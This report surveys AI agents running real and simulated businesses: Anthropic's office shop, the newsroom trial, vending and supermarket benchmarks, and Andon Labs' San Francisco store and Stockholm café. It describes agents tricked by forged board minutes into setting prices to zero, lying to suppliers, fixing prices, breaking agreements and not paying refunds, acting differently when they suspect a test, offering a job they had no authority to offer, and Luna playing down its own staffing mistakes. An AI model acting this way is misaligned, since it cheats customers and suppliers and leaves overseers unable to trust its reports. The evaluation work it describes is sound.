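The agents were also willing to make illegal deals. An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash responded enthusiastically and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions from a supplier in January, and the two sides would then settle any difference from the agreed price in cash. If onions rose to $0.80, the shop would owe the engineer $60, and if they fell to $0.50, the engineer would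 owe the shop $60. The shop would have been betting on the price of onions without ever handling any.

Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that, in Anthropic's account, bans this kind of contract. Cash cancelled the deal and apologised. It had researched two wholesalers' prices but had not checked whether the contract was legal.

When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius first proposed messaging the thieves, although nobody knew who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius replied that the job would need the chief executive's approval anyway.

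Claudius also failed to protect Cash's position as chief executive. During a vote on a name for the new agent, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for it, and then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive, and the project's staff had to reinstate Cash.

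In each of these cases, somebody noticed because the agents were talking in a chat channel full of colleagues. A customer who approached an agent privately and stood to gain from an illegal contract would have no reason to point out that it was illegal. Employees also tried to buy gold bars from Claudius for less than the market price, and people outside the office would try that for profit. A safer design would let the agent sell goods by itself but prevent it from agreeing to contracts or jobs without a person's signature.

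### Reporters get everything free

By late 2025 Anthropic's staff were losing interest in tricking Claudius, so the company looked for new testers. In mid-November it lent the agent to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, wrote about it in the Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025).

The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the same model as the original shop, and had $1,000 to spend. Stern had to approve its purchases. Claudius followed the rules closely while only a few colleagues could talk to it, and refused to order cigarettes or a PlayStation 5. Stern later opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists.

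Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It responded with a two-hour "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" in which everything was free. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that it stop charging for goods, and Claudius set every price to zero. Around the same time, it agreed to buy a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red, although the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

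Requiring Stern's approval didn't stop these purchases. But she was writing an article about what the machine would do, and an unusual purchase like the fish made a better story than ordinary snacks. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how human approval would work in a business where the approver wants to make money.

After a week, Anthropic supplied a second version that ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Claudius could now place individual orders of up to $80 without approval. For a while the two agents refused price cuts and special requests. Long then gave Claudius a document describing the shop as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun, along with forged minutes in which the board suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales.

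Claudius spotted the forgery and warned Cash that the minutes appeared to be fabricated. Cash told it to accept no orders until a real board member had confirmed the meeting. But the two agents kept discussing the matter, and eventually Cash accepted the board's decision and everything was free again.

So the agents could detect a fraud but could not keep refusing it. This matters because customers need to succeed only once. If 70 journalists each make one attempt with a 1% chance of success, at least one will succeed about half the time (1 − 0.99^70 ≈ 0.51). An agent that seems reliable in any single conversation can therefore be a poor choice for a job dealing with the public.

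Anthropic and Andon suggested that Claudius's context window had filled up with old conversations, which made it easier for Claudius to lose track of its goals. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that does this kind of testing, also told Stern that the model had fewer safeguards than the models ordinary users get. If the full context window was to blame, an agent may become easier to manipulate the longer it works without having its context cleared.

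The $80 approval limit did not protect against the forged minutes because it applied to purchases, and Long had targeted prices. A fixed minimum price in the checkout software would have prevented both collapses, since each involved a price of zero. An ordinary vending machine already has this protection because customers cannot negotiate its prices.

The newsroom's results don't predict how a normal shop would do, because the journalists were competing to break the system, as Anthropic had hoped. Most ordinary customers wouldn't forge board minutes to get a snack, though a business that sold laptops this way would attract more thieves, if fewer pranksters. Still, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon, has a point when he says in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that simulated tests miss how agents behave under real economic and social pressure.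 The blog AI Weirdness considers a single in-house shop a good place to try such an agent because it can do only limited damage there.

### The shop a year later

In June 2026 Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months the machine at Anthropic was doing so well that "it started to become a bit boring", and that after a year he didn't think humans could do much better. The first claim fits the steady profits from October 2025, but Petersson has a stake in the second because his company builds businesses for AI agents to run. Fortune describes the original idea as an agent running a business with no human input, but in late 2025 people at Anthropic were still checking purchases, filling shelves and getting the agents out of bad deals.

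To support Petersson's second claim, somebody would have to let a person run a similar shop for the same customers and compare the profits. Anthropic argues that an agent doesn't need to be perfect, because firms will use it if it can compete with people at a lower cost. That is reasonable, but the agent also competes with rule-based baselines, conventional programs with fixed formulas. One might add 50% to the cost of every product and reorder when five are left.

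Such a program would never have found a supplier of Chocomel or designed a stress ball, but it also would never have sold tungsten at a loss or given away a PlayStation. For a small shop, an agent is worth its extra cost only if it earns more from special orders than it loses to customers who talk it into bad deals.

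## Simulated businesses: what the benchmarks measure and find

Nobody could tell which of Anthropic's changes had improved the results of Claude's office shop. In a simulation, researchers can restart the same business with one thing changed, run it several times to separate skill from luck, and give a conventional program the same job for comparison. They can also simulate a year of trading in less than a year, without losing real money. But simulated customers and suppliers do only what their programmers allowed for, so a model can score well using methods that would ruin a real shop.

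### From one vending machine to a supermarket

Andon Labs published its first simulation, Vending-Bench, in early 2025. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), co-founder Petersson said that most tests of language models at the time consisted of single questions, and he wanted to know whether a model could keep a business running through a long series of decisions. A whole company seemed too ambitious, so he and his partner started with a vending machine.

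In Vending-Bench 2, the current version, a model gets $500, one vending machine, and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. The new version added suppliers who try to cheat, late or missing deliveries, and customers who demand refunds, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. An older model, GPT-5.1, trusted its suppliers too much. It paid one that turned out to have gone out of business and bought cans of soda at $2.40 each, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

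Scores have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in early 2026. By late September, GPT-6 Astra led the table on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page with $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. These are averages of five or six runs, so small gaps between them mean little. Opus 5 beat the older Opus 4.7 by $245, but Opus 5's score has a margin of about $2,100 either way.

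Andon Labs, which built the simulation, calculates that a good strategy could make about $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 in the year. GPT-6 Astra earns about a quarter of that. Epoch AI treats the $63,000 as a measure of skilled human performance, but this seems too high, because a person who had to find the good suppliers and prices by trial and error would probably earn less.

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a harder task, running a supermarket. The store had shelf space for 40 of the 96 available products, and each product had five possible suppliers. Prices and sales patterns came from the records of Dominick's, an American grocery chain. The store started with a budget of 30,000 and paid 600 a day in rent.

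Zhang and colleagues reported each model's best run, and even in those runs only DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 kept the store open for all 180 days. GPT-5.5 finished with the highest net worth of any model, 24,351, which was less than it started with. A program with hand-written rules finished with 131,510.

The program made about twice as much from trading as GPT-5.5, a smaller gap than the fivefold difference in those totals. Each paid 108,000 in rent, so before rent GPT-5.5 made about 102,000 and the program about 210,000. The program also had an unfair advantage. Zhang and colleagues call it an oracle because it could read data inside the simulator that the models couldn't see.

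Even so, the comparison shows where the models went wrong. They chose the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the best-quality one 22% of the time, although poor quality led to returns and bad reviews. Customers returned 6.5% of what GPT-5.5 sold and 2% of what the oracle sold. The models also neglected most of the shop, each averaging between one and eight products checked or changed a day, compared with the oracle's 38.

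This counts against the best argument for delegation, that software can consider decisions people have no time for. The hand-written program did consider them, but the language models behaved more like a busy manager who looks at a few familiar products and ignores the rest.

### Twenty vending machines and a fixed formula

A rule-based program that sees only what the agent sees is a better baseline than an oracle. Comparing an agent with an oracle can't show a firm whether to use the agent, because no firm has a program that knows what its customers are thinking. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the rule-based comparison in *AutoVend*.

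The agent manages 20 vending machines in a simulated Shanghai, at factory sites, campuses, apartment blocks, hotels, sports venues and offices. It starts with 40,000 yuan and has 180 days to run the business, with a catalogue of 1,372 products to choose from. The machines start empty and hold 200 items each. The agent orders goods to a shared warehouse, where they arrive about three days later. It then pays 35 yuan each time a worker visits a machine to restock it, however many items the worker adds. Fixed fees come to 80 yuan a day, so an agent that did nothing would finish with 25,600 yuan.

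The score is the agent's net assets on the last day:

net assets = B + Σ cₖhₖ

Here B is cash, cₖ is what one unit of product k cost, and hₖ is the number of unexpired units of it that the agent holds anywhere. If the agent buys 100 drinks at 2 yuan each, its score doesn't change, because 200 yuan of cash has become 200 yuan of stock. If it sells one for 3 yuan, its score rises by 1 yuan. If 20 expire, its score falls by 40 yuan. Hoarding doesn't lower the score until the stock expires, since even a flavour of crisps that nobody wants counts at full cost until then.

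The agent has to work out demand from its own sales, and it never learns how many customers left because a product had run out. Inside the simulator, each product on each machine has an attraction:

w = b × √F × min(1, q/5) × (p/p̄)^−ε × E

Here b is the product's basic popularity at that site, F is the fraction of the machine that is full, q is the number of units on display, p is the price, p̄ is the usual price, and E covers weather and holidays. Customers' sensitivity to price is ε, which Shi and colleagues set between 2.4 and 3.5 depending on the type of site. If a machine is half full, a drink has two units on display, its price is 10% above usual and ε is 3, the half-empty machine cuts the drink's attraction to 71% of normal, the thin display to 40% and the price to 75%. The combined effect is a cut to about 21%.

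Sales grow more slowly than attraction. If W is the total attraction of the machine's products and U is the weight the simulator gives to buying nothing, the average number of purchases is UW/(U + W), which levels off as W grows. A full machine stocked with the best products has about 16 times the attraction of a typical real one but sells only 1.42 times as much. Random shocks lasting several days make this harder to learn.

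The rule-based baseline forecasts demand from the last 30 days of sales and uses the newsvendor rule, familiar from retail, to set stock levels. It restocks every week, favours products that have sold well, and tries price changes to see which earn more.

| Operator | Final net assets (yuan) | Assortment score | Average share of shelves filled | Stock wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 0.992 | 89% | 0.60% |
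| Rule-based baseline | 210,970 | 1.034 | 65% | 0.17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 0.817 | 61% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 0.622 | 82% | 1.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 0.500 | 32% | 0.16% |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 0.661 | 42% | 0.60% |

All 15 runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the baseline, which it did in all three of its runs. The assortment score compares the expected profit from the chosen products with that from a reference selection. All five models scored lower than a program that mostly kept whatever had sold. This suggests that a month of sales figures was more useful for choosing products than the models' general knowledge of what students and factory workers like to eat.

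Some of the other measures make the weaker agents look better than they are. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, but an agent can avoid waste by not stocking its machines. Sonnet's machines were completely empty a quarter of the time, even when the warehouse held products it could have put in them.

GPT-6.1 Sol's clearest advantage over the baseline was that it kept its machines fuller. DeepSeek's machines were nearly as full, but that wasn't enough because it stocked less popular products and spent too much on visits. In one run, a campus machine earned 5.14 yuan in gross profit between visits on two successive days. The second visit cost 35 yuan and added four items.

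Shi and colleagues estimate that the winner, GPT-6.1 Sol, could have earned another 30 yuan per machine per day, or about 109,000 yuan over the whole period, by setting better prices for the stock it had. This is probably because the demand formula puts sales from a full, well-chosen machine close to their ceiling, so doubling every price would reduce sales by only about 17% (with ε at 3). A real vending machine with a shop nearby would probably lose more. The formula also helps explain why the agents with poorly stocked machines seemed to price well, since they had less to gain from charging more.

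Shi and colleagues also rank the models by earnings per dollar of model fees. DeepSeek ranks first, earning about 28 times as much per dollar as GPT-6.1 Sol. But the fees were small. Their figures imply that a GPT run cost about $240 and a DeepSeek run about $3, while the GPT agent finished 98,000 yuan ahead of the free baseline. For an owner of 20 machines, that lead matters much more than the ranking.

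### How the agents failed

An agent can keep following a routine after it has stopped making sense. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. Some of these products needed restocking, but others had sold nothing in that period. The warehouse already held 2,158 unexpired units of one of the unsold products, and the agent ordered another 80. At 0.03 yuan a unit, storing that product cost about 65 yuan a day, nearly as much as the fixed fees for all 20 machines.

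GLM-5.3-Flash corrected a mistake but later repeated it. On day 163 it tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left in the warehouse. The simulator rejected all four requests, and the agent then sent the three units to one machine. Five days later it made the same four impossible requests, followed by the same correction. It could have written a rule to prevent this in the notebook it kept from day to day.

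A conventional program would avoid both mistakes with a line or two of code that checks each product's stock before ordering or sending it and blocks orders for anything that hasn't sold in a month. As with the missing cost column in Anthropic's shop, the easiest fix is to change the harness rather than the model. AutoVend tested each model with one general-purpose harness, so it doesn't show how well an agent would do if it could use the baseline's formulas and override them when it had a reason.

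The agents also seem to have made little use of months of feedback. In 13 of the 15 runs, their assets grew more slowly from mid-May to mid-June than from mid-January to mid-February. DeepSeek's gross profit rose, but extra spending on storage and visits used up most of the increase. Shi and colleagues warn that these results don't prove the agents failed to learn, because conditions also changed between the two periods. The earlier period included the Chinese New Year holiday.

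### How far to trust the result

Three runs per model are enough to distinguish GPT-6.1 Sol from the rest, but not GLM-5.3-Flash from DeepSeek, because those two models' results overlapped. Every run also used the same simulated world, so a model that did badly might do better with other products or a harsher winter.

Shi and colleagues based their simulation partly on real data, using six months of sales from 99 vending machines to estimate how popular each product is and how sites differ. They then tested the demand model on eight weeks of sales that they had held back. It predicted total sales almost exactly, but its errors for individual machines and weeks added up to 47% of sales. This was modestly better than assuming that each machine would sell its average for the previous four weeks, which gave errors of 56%.

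The customers' response to prices, the profit margins and the shelf lives are all assumptions. Shi and colleagues say they haven't validated the price response, and the doubled prices above show how much can depend on it. They also wrote the baseline. It uses no hidden data, but people who know how a simulation works may choose rules that suit it.

AutoVend provides little evidence about expansion because the agent has all 20 machines from the first day and can't open or close one. Shi and colleagues mention two related tests of online selling. In E-Commerce Bench, an agent runs up to four stores that share stock and are paid after a delay. In MerchantBench, a single store gets feedback after delays of different lengths. Both add difficulties that a growing business would face, but running several stores is a different task from deciding whether to open another.

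### Lies, cartels and missing refunds

In Vending-Bench 2, the agents deal with suppliers and customers by message, so they can lie. A second version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents' machines at the same location and lets the agents message each other. Andon Labs tells the agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance and reads what they wrote afterwards.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction literally. It told one supplier that it was a loyal customer that bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. The lie got it a 40% price cut, although it had bought from other suppliers and ordered from this one only once more, according to Claude World, a website that summarised Andon's report. It also persuaded its three arena rivals to join it in charging $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Futurism adds that it directed competitors to expensive suppliers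 and denied doing so months later. It promised customers refunds that it didn't pay.

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports only one kind of misconduct by this later model, price-fixing, and less of it than before. In one run, Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation's rules didn't forbid price coordination, accepted a rival's proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. When it turned down such offers, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment rather than on principle.

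Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that lying to suppliers had returned. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It started every cartel in five arena runs. In other simulations at Andon Labs, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This is limited evidence of a difference, because two models equally likely to form cartels would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many messages to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its messages that concerned coordination was also more than twice as high.

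Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the arena, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by TechFeed, a Japanese news site. Opus 5 also ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds. Without being told to, it started a wholesale business and offered competitors bulk discounts if they would let it set their retail prices. This is the closest thing to a decision to expand in any of these simulations. An owner who had asked only for a profitable vending machine might have welcomed the new business but objected to its terms.

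In September 2026 Andon Labs found no collusion by Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or Grok 4.7, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

### Does ruthlessness pay?

One worry is that dishonest agents earn more, so firms that choose an agent by its profits will end up with a dishonest one. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* presents Opus 4.6's success as the result of bending the rules.

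Lying can raise profits in the simulation. If a shop buys a drink for $1 and sells it for $2, a lie that gets the supplier to cut its price by 40% raises the profit on each drink from $1 to $1.40. But dishonesty doesn't explain the ranking of the models very well. Fable 5 lied and colluded, yet it earned less than Opus 4.7 when each ran a business alone, and it finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the arena. GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to fix prices. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that GPT-5.5 had already beaten Opus 4.7 in April with clean tactics. Altman was praising his own company's product, though he was citing Andon's results.

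Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned much less, which makes it the best case for the worry, but most of its losses had nothing to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it refused to cut the price of a Coke after sales had stopped. Honesty may have hurt it in bargaining, since Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

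Models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show how much money honesty costs a business. A better test would run one model many times with the usual instructions and many times with an added instruction to keep its promises and obey competition law. The difference in final balance would measure that cost, at least in that simulation.

Dishonesty would probably earn less in real trade, and might well lose money. Vending-Bench stops after a year and scores only the money. A real supplier who gave a 40% discount for a promised 500 units a month would soon notice that the orders had stopped, and could warn others. Customers who don't get their refunds can complain to their card company, and fines for running a cartel can be far larger than the profit on bottled water.

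### Agents that suspect a test

The agents' conduct may also depend on whether they think they are dealing with real people. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 also often recognised that it was in a simulation. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, told Sky News that recent models understand their situation well, whereas earlier ones often seemed not to realise that they were AI systems. If the agents lie because they think the business is a game, they might treat real people decently. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) rightly cautions that the simulation doesn't prove Opus 5 would act the same way in a live business.

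According to TechFeed, Petersson's answer is that nobody has established that models can tell a benchmark from a real operation the way people can tell a video game from life. That seems right, since the supply emails and sales tables that reach an agent look much the same in both cases. An agent that wrongly concluded it was in a simulation might cheat real customers.

Suspicion can also improve an agent's behaviour, which makes good results harder to trust. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it thought the simulation might punish it. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models five days before Andon Labs published its account of broken agreements and false claims. Both findings can be true, because an agent told to maximise its bank balance has incentives to deceive that a general safety test may not include. But a firm that read only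 Anthropic's figure would have had a poor idea of how the model might negotiate.

Fable 5 lied and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Some of what it did seemed worse than some of what it refused. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model avoids acts that are easy to detect rather than those that do the most harm. One evaluation is weak evidence for this, but if it is true, an owner should check for misconduct where nobody normally looks, such as in the agent's emails to suppliers, and occasionally ask suppliers what the agent has promised them.

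### Customers who can't haggle

AutoVend's customers cannot speak to the agent. A formula determines whether they buy, so they cannot ask for a staff discount or produce forged board minutes, as the customers of Claude's shops did. An agent could therefore beat AutoVend's baseline by a wide margin and still be persuaded to give away its stock in its first week in a real office.

The simulation may also be unfair to language models. Both the agent and the baseline are given data on sales, weather and public holidays, which suits a formula. An agent in a real business could read an email about a factory's upcoming night shift, or ask office workers what they would like to buy. AutoVend's agents had no chance to pick up such private knowledge, whereas the car-parts merchants did.

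Real trading results are still too sparse to show which of these errors is larger. By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with total sales of a little over $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). That is about $2,000 a machine, before subtracting the cost of goods and restocking labor. The vending company that supplied AutoVend's data could run a far better test by randomly assigning a third of its machines to an agent and a third to the rule-based program, leaving the rest with its staff, and comparing profits after six months.

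## Andon Labs' store in San Francisco and café in Stockholm

By early 2026 Andon Labs thought running vending machines had become too easy for the best models, according to its launch post, quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. So it rented a shop in Cow Hollow, an upscale part of San Francisco, for three years at $7,500 a month. It gave an AI agent called Luna up to $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Andon Market opened on 1 April. Two weeks later Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm under another agent, Mona. Both businesses served walk-in customers, and the agents hired and managed human employees.

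### What Luna decided and what people did

Luna researched the neighbourhood, chose the products, haggled with suppliers and bought the shop's internet service, NBC News reported in April. It also set the prices and opening hours and commissioned a muralist, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). To find staff, it advertised on the job site Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had never worked in retail, according to *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026).

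Petersson told NBC News that Luna had "full financial autonomy" below the $100,000 cap. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name from the shop's second week, supports this account by describing orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human approved, and a broken checkout tool that Luna escalated to "the Board". But an agent's account of its own work is weak evidence. According to Moneywise, Luna told NBC why it had chosen a particular brand of tea, then emailed within minutes to admit that the shop sold no tea. If Petersson is right, though, Andon Labs had delegated stock orders in the strict sense.

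People at Andon Labs still signed the lease, helped with permits and legally employed the workers. Leah Stamm of Andon Labs was Luna's main human contact. A separate program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule, and staff can then step in on Slack.

SFist (2026) reported that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, and Claw Times adds that a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, supplied Luna's voice. News Anyway reported that Luna was running on Claude Fable 5 by July, though Stan still named Sonnet 4.6 in August. The shop's results therefore can't be attributed to a single model.

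### Where the money went

Reports of the shop's finances appear to conflict. In August Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on The New York Times, described Luna as "down $62,000", which would have left $38,000. But LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) gave the balance that month as $61,186, and a reporter for SFGate, a local news site, found about $60,000 left in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Entrepreneur most likely mistook the remaining balance for the loss. The account had therefore lost about $39,000 in five months.

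The full loss is larger. The German trade publication etailment puts revenue and the model fees Andon Labs has to pay Anthropic at about $20,000 each over the same period. The table adds the other main costs. The wages are an estimate that assumes one person works the 56 weekly opening hours listed on the shop's website at $20 an hour.

| First five months | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales | $20,000 |
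| Rent, at $7,500 a month | −$37,500 |
| Wages (estimate) | −$24,600 |
| Stock bought by late April | −$15,000 |
| Model fees | −$20,000 |
| Result | −$77,100 |

The stock figure comes from Good Morning America, which reported on 23 April that Luna had spent about $15,000 on inventory and sold $2,000 worth. Later orders, the mural and the security system would increase the loss, while any stock Luna can still sell would reduce it.

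Even without the model fees, these costs exceed sales by about $57,000, which is $18,000 more than the account lost. If the account had covered the rent and stock, it would have had about $6,500 left for wages, or roughly $5 an hour. The $60,000 balance therefore almost certainly excludes some of the rent or wages, as well as the model fees. Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff, so it may well have paid either bill itself.

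SFGate's reporter stressed that revenue lagged far behind the cost of running the model, though etailment's figures make the two about equal. The model fees, at $4,000 a month, are probably lower than a store manager's pay in San Francisco. Low sales are the bigger problem, because at about $4,000 a month they would not have covered the shop's rent even if Anthropic and every supplier had charged it nothing. If half the price of each product is profit, the shop would need monthly sales of about $33,000 to cover rent, wages and model fees.

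Luna had forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

### Candles and a $48 book

The shop's website describes Andon Market as "a curated boutique for slow living", with art prints, chess sets, notebooks, olive oil and free coffee. Luna described the range as "high tech meets slow life". The New York Times, in a passage reprinted by the Retail Owners Institute, reported "so many candles", and SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) described the shop as having no evident purpose. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

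Luna charged high prices, including $28 for a mug and $48 for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a history book that normally sells for $25. An employee said that many of the products came from Amazon, which may explain the mark-up. If Luna paid the retail price of $25 for the book, it would have to charge more than that to make a profit. Its mistake would then be buying at retail instead of from a wholesaler, which sells to bookshops at a discount.

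It's hard to tell whether Luna learned from its sales figures, which it could access. The shop took in about $90 a day in its first three weeks and roughly $130 a day over the following months, but the increase amounts to about one extra candle a day, and press coverage was also bringing in curious visitors. Sales figures by product would settle the question. If Luna was learning, it should have spent a smaller share of its money on candles when they sold slowly and lowered the book's price while copies stayed on the shelf.

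The founders also made the shop harder to run. They left out price tags so that customers would have to talk to Luna, according to the Shop! Association, a trade body. Customers pick up a telephone receiver to ask prices. When SFGate's reporter wanted an Olipop soda, the clerk wasn't allowed to sell it to him, and Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. A manager who was free to put prices on the shelves might have sold more of the same stock, so Luna isn't to blame for all of the poor sales.

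### Eggs without a stove, then no food at all

Mona's café began better. The agent posted job advertisements within days of receiving the lease and went on to hire two baristas. The café took in over $4,000 in its first 14 days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. A customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the $4,000 includes these two deals, they made up nearly a third of it.

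Mona did much worse at ordering. In the first week it bought 120 eggs for a café that had no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame", according to an Andon Labs post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

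Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the order deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, which could no longer hold the records of earlier orders. That could explain repeated orders, but not the eggs, because Mona needed information about the kitchen before buying them and could have requested it from the baristas.

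Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by early May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. He attributes the spending to needless supplies, but gloves and napkins don't cost nearly that much. The lease required a $13,000 deposit, which would account for most of the spending if Mona paid it from the same budget.

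But the losses continued. While the café ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it spent about $38,000 and took in about $9,000, according to *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, a Hebrew report for the news site ynet (Pohoryles, 2026). Andon Labs then moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cut the orders.

Mona, the AI running the Stockholm café, seems to have cut its food orders too far. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, a Vietnamese report, describes a visitor who came for a cinnamon bun in November and found the display case empty. Rubel Ali, a barista there since April, explained that Mona had stopped buying pastries and fresh food because unsold pastries were being thrown away during the summer. The only food left was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper, which keeps at room temperature. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat and left. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running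 a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (12 November 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days and that model fees often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. Assuming $6 a sale, that is less than $60 a day, compared with nearly $300 a day in the first fortnight.

The newsvendor rule shows why aiming for no waste was a mistake. Suppose a bun costs the café $1.50, sells for $5 and is worthless the next day. It is worth stocking whenever the chance of selling it is above 30%, so the café should expect to throw some buns away. If the customer would also buy a coffee that earns the café $3, the bun is worth stocking even if the chance of selling it is only 19%.

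Mona's sales records can't show this mistake, because they don't include customers who wanted a bun when the café had none. As customers stop coming, stocking food looks even less worthwhile. An agent could test demand by stocking six buns a day for two weeks and counting what else the people who bought them ordered. It could also ask Ali, who hears every day what customers want.

### Working for Luna

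Luna failed to schedule anyone for the San Francisco shop's opening day. Later in April it scheduled no staff for three days, and the shop had to close. Backlund, Andon Labs' other co-founder, said Luna then wrote messages playing down the mistake, according to ABC7 News' *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*.

Luna also approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop. Staff arrived late 27 times, and Luna answered with some version of "no worries" or "no stress". When an employee who had forgotten her credit card asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send it by Venmo but had no Venmo account. Claudius had invented a Venmo account in the office shop a year earlier.

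Other mistakes affected the staff. Luna posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel and sent people messages late at night and at weekends. It watched the shop through security cameras, and after seeing an employee on a phone during a quiet spell, it changed the staff handbook. SFist reported in April that Luna was paying women less than men. With only two or three employees, the pay gap can't show whether Luna was treating women differently or paying for experience, but an employer would still have to explain it. According to etailment, Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour rules unless the employees looked after their own rights. The Stockholm café passed a Swedish labour inspection, according to Lichtenberg's June report for Fortune.

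Most of the employees' published comments are fairly warm. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop in the morning, called Luna "the most lenient boss I have ever had", but said that it forgot things and that she had to "boss the boss". Another employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he'd ever had, under "a damn near non-entity", and was more worried that the shop wasn't making money. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, citing TIME magazine, reports that other workers found having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting".

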